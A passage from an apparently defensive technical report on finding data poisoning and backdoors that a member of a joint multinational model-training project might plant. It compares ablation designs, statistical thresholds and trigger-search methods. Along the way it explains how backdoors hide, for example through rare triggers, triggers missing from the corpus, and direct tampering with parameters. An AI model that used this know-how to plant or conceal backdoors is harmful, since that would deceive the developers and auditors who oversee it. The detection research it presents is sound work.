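This saving requires training on the members' data in blocks instead of mixing it thoroughly, and models forget earlier training as they continue on new data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of public text, then continued training separate copies, each on 50 billion tokens from a single domain. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the public model scored 55.9, the copy trained further on code scored 29.5, and the copy trained further on news scored 36.4.

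The effect of poison in an early block may likewise fade by the end of training, while the same poison in the last block would still have a strong effect. If member 4 is guilty, nine ablation models are trained on its data, some early and others late. The backdoor could be strong in some of those nine and weak in others, and the testers might blame an innocent member because the model trained without its data has a weak backdoor. They could average over several orders of members, but that would lose much of the saving.

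A cruder shortcut is to branch from the full-data baseline, say after a fifth of its training. This would cut the cost from 30% to about 25%. The shared part of training would include about 100 of the 500 poisoned documents, which was too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But if a member planted 1,250 documents, the shared part would include about 250 of them, and every branch could then have the backdoor, including the one meant to exclude that member's data. The saving hardly justifies a shortcut that works worse against a member that plants more poison.

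### Testing only the fine-tuning data

The extreme form of branching starts every run from the finished pretrained joint model and leaves out one member's fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning sets are small enough that the testers can use the full-size model. By the same derivation as for design B, the runs' compute as a fraction of the joint run's is *r* × *N* × (fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens). If the members together supply 1 billion tokens of fine-tuning examples, about a million conversations, the fraction is 3 × 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.3%, about the same as for design A.

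This test works very well for poison in the fine-tuning data, because the ablation models are as capable as the joint model and train on every poisoned example from the members they include. Lamerton and Roger planted their narrow loyalty during fine-tuning, as Souly and colleagues did with one of their backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

The test cannot detect tampering that happened before fine-tuning. If member 4 poisoned its pretraining corpus, the backdoor is already in the checkpoint and every fine-tuned copy inherits it, so the leave-one-out effect of every member is zero. This test therefore complements the others but does not replace them.

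Repeating the stages after pretraining may also become more expensive. The rule of 6 operations per parameter per token leaves out the compute used to generate text. *Reinforcement learning* generates a lot of text, because the model practises on problems and the developers reward good answers. Denain and Wu assume that this kind of training uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to put more compute into the stages after pretraining once it finds productive ways to do so. If a joint project did the same, repeating those stages would cost it more.

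### Training on separate shards

*Machine unlearning* is the study of how to remove particular data from a trained model, for instance after somebody withdraws consent. One method makes removal cheap by limiting in advance how far any piece of data can spread. It is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes it as follows:

1. Divide the data into separate sets called shards, and train one model on each. The models exchange no information.
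2. Divide each shard into slices. Train the model on the first slice, save a checkpoint, add the second slice, and so on.
3. To answer a query, put it to every model and combine the answers.
4. To remove a piece of data, find its shard and retrain only that shard's model, starting from the last checkpoint saved before its slice came in.

Retraining without a member's data removes that data's influence exactly, because the new model was not trained on it. Approximate unlearning, which edits an ordinary trained model, is mainly useful for traceback.

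If each member has its own shard, leaving out member 4 means ignoring the model trained on its shard. In the running example, training the shard models takes 1% of the joint run's compute per seed, since each corpus goes into one small model once. But a model trained on only one country's corpus is a poor basis for comparison, so design C adds trusted text.

Putting two members in each shard, with one slice per member, gives a little more variety. Five models train on 2 trillion tokens each. To leave out the second member in a shard, the testers go back to the checkpoint from before its slice. To leave out the first, they train a new model on the second member's corpus alone. With three seeds, the total is 4.5% of the joint run.

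SISA answers the original question exactly only if the joint model is a set of shard models, which few developers would want. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that the method keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs other techniques on complex ones, such as transfer learning, which starts from a model trained for something else. For an ordinary joint model, the shard models are only substitutes. As with add-one-in runs, testing them can't show whether the joint model would have learned a behaviour anyway from the rest of the pool.

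### One classifier per contributor

Dawson, Umer and Polikar's 2022 defence against poisoning has a similar structure and is an early case of training one model for every contributor. The researchers divided each of three image collections at random among five contributors. In the basic version, one malicious contributor supplied 10% of the data, stamped a trigger on all of its images and gave them all the same false label.

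Each classifier used the other contributors' images without their labels. It can learn a lot from these images about what objects look like, but not the link between the trigger and the false label. Only the classifier trained on the malicious contributor's labels learns the backdoor, and the other four outvote it.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained classifier got 87.3% of clean test images right and 12.3% of images with the trigger. About a tenth of the test images belong to the attacker's chosen class, so 12.3% is close to total failure. The vote got 93.4% right with or without the trigger. Part of its advantage over the ordinary classifier comes from its larger network and different training method, which also made it more accurate on clean images.

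The defence also worked when three of the five contributors were malicious, with accuracy on triggered images at about 92.5%. But each attacker had its own trigger, so any one trigger fooled only one of the five classifiers. Three attackers who shared a trigger and a target would have fooled a majority of the classifiers.

A joint project can't directly apply this method to language model pretraining, because the text is its own label. Removing a member's labels would also remove whatever the other models could have learned from that member's honest documents.

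Majority voting is also a problem for language models, because ten of them will write ten different paragraphs, whereas classifiers choose from a short list and can give exactly matching answers. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace SISA's majority vote for several tasks. To generate data, it drew samples from every shard's model and combined them. Under that scheme, a poisoned model would contribute its share of the samples, and the other models could not outvote it.

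Language models could vote on each next token instead. If one of ten models continues a trigger with gibberish, the other nine will probably continue it normally. But voting works only when most of the models can answer correctly. Dawson and colleagues split their images at random, so every contributor had examples of every class, whereas states will contribute data that differ in language, law and speciality. If only one model was trained on Peruvian case law, the other nine would outvote it on questions about that subject. The project would also have to run all ten models for every token it generated.

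The project can test for tampering by comparing the ten models' responses, without combining the models into a usable one. If nine respond normally to a prompt and the one trained on member 4's corpus does not, the testers have a reason to inspect member 4's data.

### Models with a removable part for each member

A project could instead build the joint model so that each member's data affects only its own part of the network. Shi and colleagues developed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data, and its structure lets a project drop a contributor afterwards.

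FlexOlmo is a *mixture-of-experts* model. In each layer it has several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them will process each token. (The compute rule counts only the parameters of the selected experts.) Shi and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary model on public text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert beside the public one, and trains only that expert on its own data. The rest of the model stays fixed, including the attention layers, which let tokens draw on one another.
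3. The owner also learns a *router embedding*, a list of numbers that determines which tokens go to its expert.
4. The developers place all the experts side by side and stack the router embeddings. The model works without any joint training.

To leave out member 4, the testers delete only its expert and its router embedding. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and scored about the same on unrelated tasks.

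This lets testers leave out a member without further training, so the only compute they need is for running the joint model eleven ways. They also test the full-size model, so they don't have to worry about missing something that a 5-billion-parameter model is too weak to show. The eleven versions share all their remaining parameters, so random differences between seeds don't blur the comparison.

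The joint model loses some quality in exchange, though not much in Shi and colleagues' tests. With four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across their benchmarks. An unrestricted mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data with twice the compute averaged 51.5, and one trained with the same compute on half the data averaged 46.3. Nobody knows what the gap would be at 500 billion parameters, and a project that wants the best possible model may not accept any loss in quality.

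Three weak points matter for sabotage. First, every expert is built on the public model, so poison in the public text survives the removal of any member. Second, an owner that trains its own expert can tamper with the parameters directly, without poisoning a document. The project should therefore collect the corpora and train the experts itself, which is possible if it pools data. Third, the developers can optionally tune all the router embeddings together, using public samples that each owner picks as similar to its data. This raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8, but it lets each owner influence how the model uses everyone else's experts, and deleting the owner's expert does not undo that influence. A project that wants clean removal should skip this step.

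*FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces FlexOlmo's full-size experts with smaller ones and matches or improves on FlexOlmo on most benchmarks with a third of the memory. That would make it practical to give dozens of members an expert each, although a smaller expert may learn less from a member's data.

In *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), groups of experts form during training without being defined in advance. The router picks a pool of experts for each document, and all the document's tokens are routed within that pool. The model has 14 billion parameters, with 1 billion active for any token. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered its performance by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for a standard mixture-of-experts model. But the groups form around subjects such as mathematics or code, regardless of who supplied the text. Member 4's legal documents share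 experts with everyone else's, so the testers can't switch off member 4 alone. Assigning the pools by supplier would restore that ability, but it might also bring the quality loss that Wang and colleagues attribute to dividing the data in advance.

Modularity is harder to preserve after pretraining. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, stopped the mathematics expert from improving at all during reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues had to let the shared layers change during each expert's training and then average them across experts, so deleting an expert from the merged model leaves its contribution to the average behind. Testers could avoid this by keeping each expert's version of the shared layers from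 before the merge. To leave one expert out, they would average the remaining versions again and retrain the router, which took only 5% of the fine-tuning data in the paper.

A different approach reserves some of an ordinary model's parameters for particular data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of the network for one subject. Text on that subject could change only the reserved parameters. Much of the remaining text passed through the model with those parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, permanently setting the reserved parameters to zero after training removed biology knowledge. The method slowed general learning by 6%.

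The method has an advantage over retraining when the labels are unreliable. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. The unlabelled Spanish still mostly changed the reserved parameters, and the method removed Spanish better than training without the labelled Spanish text did. An ordinary leave-one-out run fails if a member slips unlabelled documents into the pool, but with this method the reserved parameters might absorb some of them. This may work less well for poisoned documents than for Spanish, which is easy to recognise, because a saboteur can make them look like any other member's data.

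*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It used a similar technique to confine repeated passages to certain neurons, and the model was worse than a standard one even before the researchers removed those neurons. However, it used an earlier version of the technique, which Shilov and colleagues also found more damaging than their own, so the two results may be compatible. Both experiments reserved one set of parameters for one kind of data. A project with ten members would need ten sets in the same network, and each would have to hold a whole national corpus instead of a single subject.

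## Comparing the models and deciding whether a difference is real

Even if every member is honest, the full-data baseline and the ten ablation models will differ somewhat from one another. The testers therefore need to decide what to measure and how large a difference must be to count as evidence of tampering.

### What to measure

For the running example, assume a list of 200 measures.

| Kind of measure | What the testers score | Number |
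|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of correct answers in mathematics, science, reading, coding and each member's language | 60 |
| Refusals | Share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and share of harmless ones that it refuses by mistake | 30 |
| Political and factual slant | Probability the model gives to each side of a disputed question, and to true and false versions of a statement | 40 |
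| Code security | Share of the model's programs that contain a known type of security flaw | 20 |
| Named states and persons | Change in the answer when only the name in the prompt changes | 40 |
| Next-token divergence | How far two models' predictions differ on the same text | 10 |

For the measures that involve named states, testers change only the state named in the question. For example, they ask the baseline whether member 4 was right to expel a group of journalists, ask the same question about the other nine members, and record how much the answers about member 4 differ from the rest. They repeat this with every ablation model. If training on member 4's data made the model excuse member 4, the difference should be smaller in the model trained without that data.

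Next-token divergence needs no guess about what a saboteur wanted. The testers run two models over the same text and compare the probabilities that each gives to every possible next token *v*:

*D* = average over positions of Σ *p*(*v*) · ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Here *p* comes from the baseline and *q* from the ablation model. If the baseline gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the ablation model gives each 0.5, then *D* at that position is about 0.37. *D* is zero only when the predictions match exactly, so two models that differ only in seed also have a positive *D*. The testers should measure that amount by comparing two baselines, then subtract it. A large remainder shows where the models differ but not whether the difference is bad, so somebody has to read the passages where the remainder is largest.

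A measure is useless if none of the small models can do the task. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens and tested them on MMLU, a general knowledge test. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, they scored 25.9%, about the same as guessing. When the researchers instead checked which full answer each model assigned the highest probability, the models scored 37.5% and their scores varied less between seeds. Anthropic notes that testers must fine-tune a model to write code before they can reliably measure a backdoor that makes it produce vulnerable code, so every small model should go through the same fine-tuning before that test.

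Recording probabilities as well as right and wrong answers also reduces noise. Madaan and colleagues found much higher signal-to-noise ratios for the probability of the right answer than for accuracy. On COPA, a test about causes and effects, the ratio rose from 39 to 662. This increase overstates the benefit, because they counted the average score as the signal, and a model with no ability at the task still averages about 0.5 on COPA's two-option questions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as how widely scores spread across models trained on different data, which is closer to what testers need. It also recommends perplexity over accuracy.

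### Settling the list in advance

Before the first run, the testers should write down the measures, the prompts, the number of seeds, the threshold, and the rule for discarding failed runs. With ten members and 200 measures, anyone who looks at the results first can find a striking difference and then a reason why it matters. The temptation to choose the rules afterward is stronger when the members are governments, since each would like a threshold that clears its own data. They will find it easier to agree on a threshold before anyone knows whose data it will flag.

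Members shouldn't see the exact prompts, however. A member that knew them could tamper in ways they wouldn't detect, or add the answers to its data. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining corpus, favors tests that can be kept out of the training data for this reason. In a leave-one-out comparison, leaked test questions look like useful training data, because removing the member's data lowers the score. The project could publish the prompt categories and leave the prompts with a third party until the runs end.

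At this stage, the testers can also use a single trial run to find and drop the noisiest benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting points and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. On one science test, a 1-billion-parameter model's score varied within a 1.7-point range over its last 30 checkpoints.

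### Why models differ when nobody has tampered

Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. The standard deviation of the final scores was 0.12 percentage points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with about 10,000 questions, but 1.75 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.

Smaller models trained on less text are probably noisier. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, the same amount of text as in design A, with eight seeds. Accuracy on some benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 points by chance alone. It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

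Sometimes a whole run goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores were mostly consistent, but two of the ten largest models did much worse after sudden spikes in their training loss. Even when average scores were similar, models that differed only in seed often disagreed on single questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Testers should therefore average over hundreds of prompts. In traceback, where they start with one prompt that produced a bad output, they should write many variations of it.

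Measures of attitude seem less stable than measures of skill. Gender-bias scores varied widely across van der Wal and colleagues' runs, and they attributed this to small, poorly made tests. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and tested them for cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement known from psychology. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but averaging over seeds showed a stable pattern. Neither experiment measured political slant, but it may well vary in the same way.

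The noise also varies widely between measures, so each needs its own standard deviation. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammar test and training setup. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap was at least 0.16 in a tenth of the combinations. If the list of 200 behaves similarly, about 20 measures will be at least eight times as noisy as the typical one.

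Fine-tuning adds its own randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed, and the results varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from having only 1,000 test questions. For pretraining, Madaan and colleagues found that variation between seeds was usually well below the uncertainty from the number of questions. Testers should therefore measure the variation between seeds separately for each stage.

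Scoring can also be noisy, because a model that samples its answers may answer differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 evaluations of the same models on mathematics tests, one of which had only 30 questions. Using more questions and more samples reduces this noise without retraining.

Removing a contributor's data can also cause a difference by itself. In design B, each ablation model trains on 10% less text than the baseline, so all ten may be slightly weaker.

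The other cause, the loss of legitimate content, is much harder to deal with. Suppose member 6 supplies nearly all the pool's Portuguese. Without its data, the model reads Portuguese badly, misses harmful requests written in it, and knows less about Brazilian politics. Dozens of the 200 measures change at once, in every seed. A significance test will correctly identify these differences as real even though tampering didn't cause them, because the test only rules out chance.

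### Controls

The basic control is to repeat every run with several seeds. Each seed is more useful if the runs are paired, meaning that the baseline and all ten ablation models start from the same random parameters and train on the shared documents in the same order. For its paired runs, *LoRIF* also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and used software settings that make the arithmetic repeatable.

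Pairing runs by seed reduced the noise in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tested whether training first on artificial data improves a 3-billion-parameter model. The ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 in three seeds, a range of 0.5 points, while the gain within each seed was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, a range of 0.2. Pairing did not give a consistent result on a grammar test, where the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed, so a single pair of runs could have shown either a loss or a gain. If the testers can share only the starting point between runs, that is probably better than sharing only the batches, because batch composition (which examples the model trains on together) added less noise than the starting point did in the image experiments in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*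 (2023).

*Replacement data* fills the slots that the missing member's documents would have taken. It keeps every run the same length and leaves the remaining documents in their places. Design A already equalises length by sampling a little more from the other nine members. For member 6, the replacement should be Portuguese text from a source the project trusts. Design A would need about 10 billion tokens of this text and design B a trillion, which may not exist. If Portuguese skills recover and some other difference remains, that difference comes from something particular to member 6's text. Exempting Portuguese from the test instead would let member 6 hide its tampering there.

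A *dummy run* leaves out a random tenth of the pool instead of one member's corpus. It loses as many tokens as a real ablation run, but no language or subject disappears. It also keeps about 450 of the 500 poisoned documents, so under design B its model should still have the backdoor if the baseline does. The differences between the dummy models and the baseline show how much models vary when no single member's corpus has been removed. A run without an honest member's unusual corpus will still stand out from the dummy runs, so testers need replacement data as well.

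### How large a difference has to be

Testers usually call a difference real if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Ten members and 200 measures give 2,000 comparisons, so about 100 would pass even if everyone were honest. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. A normally distributed quantity has that chance of falling more than 4.2 standard deviations from its mean in either direction (*z* = 4.2).

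Let σ be the standard deviation of a measure between seeds, and let each model have *r* seeds. The difference between two averages of *r* runs has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*r*), so with three seeds

smallest difference that counts = *z* × σ × √(2/*r*) = 4.2 × σ × √(2/3) ≈ 3.4σ

Shortening the list hardly helps. With 20 measures instead of 200, *z* falls to 3.7 and the threshold to 3.0σ.

This calculation assumes that the testers know σ. If they estimate it from the six runs they are comparing, three on each side, the estimate will often be too low because three runs can land close together by chance. Student's *t* distribution accounts for this. With so few runs, it raises the critical value from 4.2 to about 22, so the difference must exceed 18 estimated standard deviations, which makes the test nearly useless.

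The testers can avoid most of this by pooling the variance estimates from all the models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) pooled variances this way in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* to measure retraining noise in a different kind of experiment, which trained many models on random subsets of a dataset. They calculated the variance between seeds for each subset and averaged it over all the subsets, which worked with as few as two seeds per subset. In the running example, pooling over the baseline and ten ablation models lowers the critical value to 5.3 and the threshold to 4.3σ. Pooling assumes that a measure is about equally noisy in all eleven models.

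| Seeds per model | Small runs in total | Threshold if σ is known | Threshold if σ comes from the two models compared | Threshold if σ comes from all eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 3.4σ | 18σ | 4.3σ |
| 5 | 55 | 2.7σ | 5.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 10 | 110 | 1.9σ | 2.5σ | 2.0σ |

Going from three seeds to ten halves the pooled threshold but takes 3.3 times the compute. Ten seeds still use only 1.1% of the joint run's compute in design A, but in design B they would use as much as the joint run.

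Without any extra training runs, the testers can compare member 4's ablation model with the average of the other nine ablation models, all of which trained on member 4's data, instead of with the baseline. That average uses 27 runs instead of three, which lowers the pooled threshold from 4.3σ to 3.2σ, and all the models have the same length of training. Pairing by seed could lower the threshold further, halving it if pairing halves the noise in a difference.

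All these thresholds rely on the normal curve, and the odds of a one-in-40,000 event depend on its far tails, which nobody has trained enough models to check. Failed runs like the two in *PolyPythias* suggest that extreme results are more common than the curve predicts. Testers can check a threshold by putting ten dummy models through the whole procedure. If the threshold is sound, there should be only about a one-in-twenty chance of any false alarm across all 2,000 dummy comparisons. Several false alarms would mean that the threshold is too low.

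In design A, the testers can do without the curve. They train 199 dummy models and record each model's largest difference on any measure, in units of that measure's σ. They flag a member only if its largest difference exceeds all 199. An honest member whose data is much like everyone else's would be flagged 1 time in 200, so ten such members would produce a false alarm at most 5% of the time. With three seeds each, the dummy models would take about 6% of the joint run's compute.

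### What the comparison can catch

Madaan and colleagues' standard deviations turn these thresholds into points on actual tests.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference needed with 3 seeds | Difference needed with 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
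| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

The test can detect a contributor that slightly weakened the model's common sense. With three seeds, it can detect one that weakened the model's programming only if the tampering removed nearly two thirds of a 7-billion-parameter model's small programming ability. The test catches effects of these sizes only half the time, because chance moves the measured difference up or down. To catch tampering 90% of the time with three seeds, the true effect must be about one standard deviation larger.

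The direction of a difference helps to distinguish sabotage from the ordinary effect of removing good data, which usually makes a model worse. If the model reasons better, refuses more harmful requests or writes safer code without member 4's data, that is much more suspicious than a loss of skill. Changes in the model's opinions can't be judged this way, because neither direction counts as better. If a slant measure has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, we can detect a shift of about 9 points with three seeds and about 4 points with ten. A member that supplies a tenth of the pool could plausibly cause a shift that large by slanting much of its corpus, and even design A would detect it. However, the same shift could come from a national press that honestly favours its government.

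Comparing averages can miss tampering that takes hold in only some runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found training images whose removal greatly changed how much the results varied between runs but barely changed their average. The effect of poisoning can also vary between seeds. The agent backdoor, for example, worked on 24% of prompts with one seed and 84% with another. If models trained with three seeds comply with 0%, 0% and 90% of harmful requests, the run at 90% matters more than the 30% average. The testers should therefore also investigate any run whose result falls far outside the range of the dummy runs.

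A backdoor that activates only on a trigger will usually leave all 200 measures unchanged. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching model behaved normally without the trigger, even after phrases that resembled it, so running more seeds would not help detect this kind of backdoor.

| Cause | What it looks like in the results | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky seed | One measure moves for one member, mostly because of one run | Train new seeds |
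| Failed training run | Many unrelated skills drop together in one run | Look for spikes in the training loss |
| Unusual baseline | All ten members have the same effect on one measure | Compare each ablation model with the other nine |
| Fewer tokens | Every ablation model is slightly weaker, and so is every dummy model | Add replacement data |
| Honest loss of content | Removing one member weakens one language or subject in every seed | Replace the data with trusted text of the same kind |
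| Leaked test questions | Removing one member lowers the score on one test only | Write new questions of the same kind |
| Noisy scoring | The result changes when the testers score the same models again | Use more questions and more samples |
| Task too hard for small models | Every model scores at chance | Use an easier format or record probabilities |
| Broad tampering | Removing one member moves a group of related measures in every seed, often for the better | Check that the effect survives replacement data |
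| Poison that takes hold in some runs | Models trained with one member's data vary widely between seeds, and the model without it does not | Compare the spread as well as the average |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | No measure moves | None of these measures will reveal it |

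## Triggers the tester does not know

Averages hide a rare trigger for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of the test prompts, changes the measured behaviour by *d* on those prompts, and changes nothing on the rest. Then

average difference between the two models = *p* × *d*

Take a backdoor that raises compliance with harmful requests by 90 points. If one test prompt in ten contains the trigger, the full-data baseline and the ablation model without the guilty member differ by 9 points on average. Three seeds can just about establish a difference of that size on a measure that varies by 2 points between seeds. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the difference is 0.009 points, and bringing the threshold down that far would take millions of seeds. (This assumes design B or C. In design A the small models never acquire the backdoor, so *d* is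 zero too.)

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) measured what happens when *p* falls to zero. The researchers fine-tuned models so that a planted name or sentence kept appearing whenever the model did one kind of task, such as writing verse. The task acts as the trigger. Their audit compares the fine-tuned model with its clean original on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where the next-token predictions differ most. It then searches the answers for strings that recur in the fine-tuned model's output and never occur in the original's. The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models, including 45 of the 53 that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. The audit flagged the other eight only because the planted content had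 spread to other tasks.

The testers should compare the two models prompt by prompt and read the prompts on which the models differ most. A single prompt that contains the trigger is then enough, but they still have to find one.

### Guessing the trigger

Random guessing is very unlikely to find an exact trigger. If the trigger is three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possibilities. A million prompts of 1,000 random tokens each contain about 10⁹ three-token sequences, so they have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger. A 50% chance would require roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ tokens, 70 times as much text as the whole pool.

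Many backdoors are less exact than that. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models random subsets of the tokens in a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates, especially to three or more of the tokens, and Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also brought out harmful answers. This isn't universal, since Souly and colleagues' language-switching model ignored phrases that resembled its trigger. But where it holds, the search becomes much easier:

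| What sets off the backdoor | Possible forms | Chance that the million prompts contain it |
|---|---|---|
| All three tokens, in order | 10¹⁵ | about 1 in a million |
| One particular pair of neighbouring tokens | 10¹⁰ | about 1 in 10 |
| One particular token | 10⁵ | practically certain (about 10,000 prompts) |

Even in the last row, testers who looked only at the average would miss the backdoor, because the token occurs in 1% of the prompts and so moves the average by only 0.9 points if *d* is 90. To find the token, they have to sort the prompts by the tokens they contain, or try every token in the vocabulary by itself.

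Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a post on the forum LessWrong, ran a scan of this kind on models they had backdoored, using 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. In most of the models backdoored to comply with harmful requests after a one-token trigger, the planted token ranked high. Many other tokens worked too, and in one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. An ablation model helps testers narrow such a list. They can drop any token that unlocks harmful answers in both the ablation model and the baseline, because it exploits a weakness the two share. A token that works only on the baseline points to the omitted member's data, whether it is the planted trigger or a side effect of the poison.

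A vocabulary scan does not find triggers defined by their meaning, such as a date or a type of user. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers like "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Prompting with the member's own documents

Many attacks put the trigger in the poisoned documents, as Souly and colleagues did in their gibberish experiment. A tester who runs member 4's documents through both the baseline and the model trained without them will therefore eventually input the trigger to both models, even without knowing what it is.

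Inspecting a random sample of the documents is unlikely to reveal an unknown trigger. Member 4's corpus has a billion documents, 500 of them poisoned, so a random sample of a million has a 61% chance of containing no poisoned documents. A sample of six million would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, but a single odd document among six million is easy to overlook.

Scoring the whole corpus is affordable. Scoring a text takes about a third of the compute of training on it, because it needs only the forward pass. Scoring member 4's trillion tokens with both the baseline and the ablation model takes 2 × 10²² FLOP. Doing this for all ten members, with one seed each, takes about 0.7% of the joint run's compute, or about $500,000 using Denain and Wu's midpoint figures.

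The testers then compute the divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in each document. In a gibberish document, the predictions should be similar up to the trigger. Just after it, the baseline should spread its probability over thousands of unrelated tokens, while the ablation model still predicts ordinary prose. Testers should rank single positions rather than whole documents, because the divergence is large at only a few tokens and averaging over 1,000 would dilute it.

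Much of the highest-ranked text will be untampered. A national corpus is full of passages that recur thousands of times, such as legal notices, oaths, website footers and standard forms. The baseline has memorized them, and the ablation model never trained on them. If only one token in a million falls in such a passage, the testers will find a million suspicious positions in member 4's corpus, compared with about 500 that follow a trigger.

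Sun and colleagues found that comparing a model with its clean original reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. Their search for recurring strings flagged 96 of 430 checks on clean models without the comparison and none with it. But the complete audit, which concentrates on the tasks that changed most, still flagged one clean model in 30, because honest fine-tuning had taught it to write "make sure" in dialogue summaries. Another clean model failed because of the word "record". Each model had learned its wording from its own training data, as a baseline learns a member's boilerplate.

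Testers can shorten the list of flagged strings by putting each one in front of a few dozen unrelated prompts and checking whether it changes the baseline's answers but not the ablation model's. The footer of a government website may lead the baseline to recite the rest of the footer, but it should not make the model help with a cyberattack. The prompts should include harmful requests, programming tasks and questions about named states, since a backdoor may affect only one of these. Testing a million strings on 30 prompts of 100 tokens each takes 3 billion tokens, a small fraction of the corpus the testers have just scored.

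### A behaviour that appears nowhere in the corpus

Searching the corpus for the trigger fails if the trigger isn't in it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used altered documents to indirectly teach language models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears anywhere in the training text. The purpose was defensive, since a dataset's owner could later give the secret prompt to somebody else's model to find out whether its developers had trained on the data.

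The researchers pretrained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were altered text. The altered models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so capability scores in a leave-one-out comparison would probably not have changed. The owner's test still gave odds below 1 in 10⁵⁵ that an untampered model would match the secret so well.

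It is hard to say how many documents a member of a joint project would have to alter to do this. In a run on 5 billion tokens, 0.005% is 250,000 tokens, or 250 documents in the running example. If the number of altered documents matters, as with Souly and colleagues' backdoors, a member could do this with fewer than 500. If their share of the training data matters, a pool of 10 trillion tokens would need about 500,000. The result is also narrower than a full backdoor. The secret responses were one to five tokens long, and the researchers checked whether those tokens were among the model's 20 most probable predictions. Nobody has shown that the method can teach a model to obey harmful requests or to favour a government.

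The owner in *Winter Soldier* knew the other model's architecture and its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. A project could therefore choose both only after the members have delivered their corpora, or keep them confidential until then. Removing duplicates should also help, because the researchers inserted each altered text repeatedly. Any repetition that survives might show up when the testers score the corpus, since the baseline would predict those texts better than the ablation model does. Testers would miss this clue if they discarded every memorised passage as boilerplate without checking why it repeats.

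### Microsoft's scanner

The methods so far look for the trigger in prompts or documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, try to get it out of the model. Their scanner starts with no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does, and works in four steps:

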